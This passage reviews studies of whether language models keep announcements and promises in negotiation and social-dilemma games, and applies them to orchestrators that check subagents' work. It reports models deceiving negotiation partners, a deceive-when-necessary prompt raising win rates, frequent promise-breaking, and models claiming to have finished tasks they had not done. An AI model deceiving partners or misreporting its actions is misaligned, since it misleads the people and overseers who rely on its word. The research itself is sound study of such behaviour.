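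People also differ in how reliably they keep their announcements. In Pogrebna and colleagues' study, some leaders never broke an announcement, others always did, and six of the 24 never contributed anything when they led. A follower facing an unknown leader from this population has some reason to give the announcement weight, because reputation theory requires only a small chance that the leader is a committed type, and the chance in these groups was not especially small.

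### Deals between people and models

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, had people and language models play a board game based on *Risk*, in which four players, each with a secret objective, fight over 12 territories. Players can negotiate privately and agree, for example, not to attack each other or to send troops, but nothing enforces the deals. Forty people played 82 games, with one person against three models in each. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with models only.

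People kept 65.4% of their agreements. The models that took their places, drawn at random from six, kept 70.2%, which is not a significant difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, significantly more than people did. The abstract calls people significantly less reliable than the models, which is too strong because the difference between people and the randomly drawn models was not significant. The promises also differed, with models offering to send troops about six times as often per deal as people did.

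Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its agreements more reliably than the mixed group, but it was deceptive in more of its negotiations. The researchers compared the models' private reasoning with their messages and counted at least one deceptive message in 31.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the mixed group. A model may deceive its partner about its objectives, for example, and still carry out what it agreed to.

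The models benefited from making deals even though nobody could enforce them. In a larger set of games, the mixed group of models won 22.2% of the time, while a model that could not negotiate won 12.3%. But a model whose prompt told it to deceive when necessary won 32.7%, so willingness to deceive was an advantage, at least in this game.

### Nine models with promises they did not make

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether a model keeps a promise that it could break unobserved. They used six one-shot games with three to five players. In three games, each player chooses between two options, such as ordering a cheap or an expensive dish when the table splits the bill. In the other three, each player picks a number from 0 to 5, such as how many fish to take from a shared lake.

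The researchers assigned the models' promises. In the prompt, they gave each model the rules, the announcement it had supposedly made and the announcements of the others, then asked for its actual choice. They did this five times for every possible combination of announcements and took the most common answer in each case. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model departed from its announcement.

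| Model | Promises broken |
| :- | :- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% |
| Average | 56.6% |

The average rate of broken promises, 56.6%, is hard to interpret without a baseline. Consider a player that works out its move from the rules and the others' announcements and ignores its own. Since every possible announcement comes up equally often, this player breaks its promise in half of the scenarios in the three games with two options and in five sixths of those in the games with six, which averages 66.7%. GPT-5-mini broke its promises at exactly that rate at every group size.

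Most of these models behaved as if the promise mattered only a little, and a few as if it didn't matter at all. Only Qwen3-30B stayed well below the baseline. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, score the explanations given for 20,428 broken promises. In most models, the majority of explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise, which fits this behavior. The researchers can't rule out that the models noticed but didn't mention it, since the prompt asked only for brief reasoning.

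The models broke promises more often when this would not harm the group. Shi and colleagues worked out who would gain from each deviation if the other players kept to their announcements. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could raise their own payoff without harming the group, but 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense.

The prompts instructed the models to maximise their own payoff and did not mention keeping promises. A person given those instructions and a promise written by someone else might not feel very bound by it either. The result is best taken as evidence that an announcement in the prompt doesn't by itself bind a model. It is weaker evidence about how a model treats a promise it has made in its own words.

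### When models write their own announcements

A second experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), fills part of that gap. Groups of five models played the same six kinds of game for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, read the earlier announcements, made its own public announcement, and chose an action. It then saw what everyone had done and gave each of the others a trust score to take into the next round. The researchers ran 126 conditions, 20 times each, with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In 18 conditions all five players were the same model, and the rest mixed two models.

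No model was simply honest or dishonest:

- GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the bill-splitting game and 15.3% in the Weakest Link game, in which the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.
- Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% in Weakest Link to 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to bear a burden for the rest.
- Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10.2% in the fishing game to 98.6% in a game about visiting a bar that is fun only when it is less than half full.

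The paper's conclusion attributes the range from 0% to 98.6% to a single model, but the 0% is Claude's and the 98.6% is Llama's.

The theory of talk roughly predicts the contrast between GPT-5.2's two figures. In the Weakest Link rules that Shi and colleagues published with the one-shot games, each player gets 3 for every unit of the lowest effort and loses 2 for every unit of its own. If the others all put in 4, a player who puts in 3 gives up 3 to save 2, and one who puts in 5 loses 2 for no gain. An announced effort is therefore self-enforcing once the others match it. A promise to order the cheap dish in the bill-splitting game is not self-enforcing, because with five diners, switching to the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and only 1.2 to its share of the bill.

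The models didn't follow the self-enforcing pattern from the start. In Weakest Link, GPT-5.2 broke 57% of its announcements in the first round and 11% in the last, while Llama's rate fell from 72% to 10%. In the bill-splitting game, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 never improved in that game, and in the Volunteer's Dilemma its rate rose from 10% to more than 30% within five rounds.

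A high rate of broken announcements doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was exploited. In the bill-splitting game, everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. GPT-5.2 promised cheap and ordered expensive, so everyone got 2. Llama broke its announcements just as often, but it announced expensive and ordered cheap, and its groups averaged 2.99. Accurate announcements don't guarantee a good result either. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played this game together, both began by promising cheap and ordering expensive. By the fourth round they were announcing expensive and ordering it, and their trust scores had risen from about 1.3 to about 4 on a five-point scale, but their payoffs stayed at 2 throughout.

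In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the private plan already described the deviation more than 90% of the time. Most of these deviations were therefore not last-minute changes of mind, though the planning prompt had separate questions about what the model would do and what it would say, which tends to encourage different answers. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it had planned only 4.5% of its deviations.

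Mixed groups produced the most worrying result. In the bill-splitting game, one Llama agent playing with four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82, while the others averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. These payoffs would result if the majority always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one 31% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 52% of the time with Claude. Letting Llama announce last didn't help, and the gaps lasted for all ten rounds.

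Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. A simpler possibility is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish whatever the others announce. In groups made up only of Llama models, it also ordered the cheap dish almost every time, after everyone had announced the expensive one. Either way, someone who combines models from different companies can't assume that they will respond to announcements in the same way. The gaps were much smaller in the other games, at no more than about 0.45.

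OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models than the ones tested in these two experiments, so the rates describe only the versions tested. How the rates vary from game to game is more likely to hold for newer models than the rates themselves.

### Promises that fail without any temptation

A leader can also fail to keep a promise that it has no reason to break. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, placed an assistant in a company chat channel. A team member asks it to do something later, such as booking a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Then someone cancels the request. Only the team member, or someone the team member has named, can release the assistant from its promise, so it still holds if any other colleague says "don't bother".

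Two of the larger models usually dropped the promise when someone other than the original requester cancelled it. When given no instructions on who may cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of cases after a colleague cancelled it directly, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. After a manager cancelled it, they dropped it in 97% and 100% of cases, respectively, although it is debatable whether a manager should be able to cancel. When a bot announced the cancellation, however, GPT-6.1 Sol checked with the original requester in 97% of cases.

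Smaller models made the opposite mistake. Qwen3.5-9B carried out 69% of the requests that the requester had cancelled, often after acknowledging the cancellation a few turns earlier. Several models also failed to keep promises that nobody had cancelled. Llama 3.1 8B failed 64% of the time, partly because one type of request left out information the model needed.

Two fixes helped with different faults. Adding a paragraph that states who may cancel a request raised the share of fully correct responses from 50% to 81% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 35% to 63% for Qwen3.8-27B. The paragraph didn't stop smaller models from carrying out cancelled requests. Having the model keep a written list of open promises stopped this in four of the five models Wei and colleagues tested with it. With both the list and the paragraph, the smaller OpenAI model GPT-6 Luna got 83% right, compared with 49% with the paragraph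 alone.

An orchestrator with many subagents is in much the same position as this assistant. Suppose it has promised one subagent not to change a shared interface, and a second subagent reports that the first no longer needs that promise. A model that drops promises whenever anyone says it can will change the interface, even though the first subagent has built on the promise and only that subagent could release the orchestrator from it.

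Other promises fail because the speaker could never have kept them. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) tested models on 293 requests, such as setting a reminder for tomorrow. An assistant without tools can't do this, because it runs only when the user writes to it. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3) failed in 45.9% of their replies. They promised something impossible in 37.2% and claimed to have already done what was asked in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, but it also judged all the replies, including its own. It was somewhat too strict with the open models, but their failure rate is still at least 31.5% after a correction based on human labels.

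Telling the open models how their software worked cut the failures to 25.0% when they had no tools. When they had a scheduling tool, this made no difference, and they still sometimes promised a reminder without setting one. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones was more effective, and removed nearly all the failures when the models had no tools.

This kind of failure is easier to handle because the system's configuration determines in advance whether the promise can be kept. If an orchestrator tells a subagent that it will rerun the tests, then before delivering the message, software could check that the orchestrator has a tool for running tests and will still be running when the subagent finishes. This check wouldn't ensure that the orchestrator reruns the tests, but it would catch promises that the orchestrator can't keep.

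### Messages that steady a model's behaviour

Announcements may also affect the agents that make them. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let pairs of models play four games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message before each choice. The models were versions of Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

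The average combines two very different groups of models. Without messages, Qwen and Granite switched in more than 90% of rounds, mostly by alternating mechanically between the two actions, and messages nearly eliminated this switching. Messages reduced switching by only 14.5 percentage points for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon. In five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, messages made behaviour significantly less steady.

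With steadier play, both players also chose the cooperative action more often, and the average payoff per round rose by between 0.4 and 1.0 in games whose payoffs run from 0 to 5. But Lorè and colleagues measured whether a model repeated its last action, not whether it did what it had said. A model that announces cooperation but defects every round would count as perfectly steady. Steadiness still helps a follower somewhat, because a leader that repeats its actions is easier to learn about than one that alternates, whatever the leader announces.

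### What an orchestrator's announcement is worth

Suppose an orchestrator in the checking game announces a checking rate but makes only a share k of the promised checks, more out of habit than calculation. A subagent that knows this expects a check with probability k times the announced rate, and works properly if that probability is above 1/4. If the orchestrator announces a rate of 0.30, it must make more than five sixths of the promised checks to get proper work. If it promises to check every task, it only has to make more than a quarter of them.

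| Share of promised checks made | Orchestrator's payoff if it announces 0.30 | Orchestrator's payoff if it announces a check on every task |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 8.4 |
| 100% | 9.4 | 8.0 |

Checking 30% of tasks is nearly ideal under a binding commitment, but it is a poor rate to announce when the commitment does not bind. People and models in O'Neill and colleagues' board game kept between 65% and 78% of their agreements, and Pogrebna and colleagues' leaders kept about half of their promises to contribute. An orchestrator with a similar record would get a payoff of less than 1 per task from announcing a rate of 0.30 and more than 8 from promising to check everything. This calculation assumes that k reflects habit. An orchestrator that chose its checks strategically would be back at the Nash equilibrium.

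It also assumes that the subagent considers the announcement, and this assumption has the least evidence behind it. In most of these games, peers decide simultaneously, and the experiments with human leaders gave those leaders no power over anyone. Shi and colleagues told their models to maximise their own payoffs against rivals. A subagent normally has instructions to complete a task for the agent above it, and it treats that agent's messages as direction. An announced check might influence it more than it would a peer. The subagent might also do the same work whatever the message says about checks, in which case the announcement neither helps nor harms.

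The evidence best supports relying on announcements that are self-enforcing. GPT-5.2 and Llama came to keep their announcements in the Weakest Link game, where matching the others is in everyone's interest, and Claude kept all of its own. An orchestrator can therefore reasonably coordinate subagents by announcing a file format, an interface or the order of the work. If it promises to check work, to accept an honest report of failure or to leave a decision alone, it may later have a reason to break the promise, or may forget it. For those promises, a designer would do better to have the software record what the orchestrator has promised each subagent, and to state in the standing instructions who may cancel a promise.
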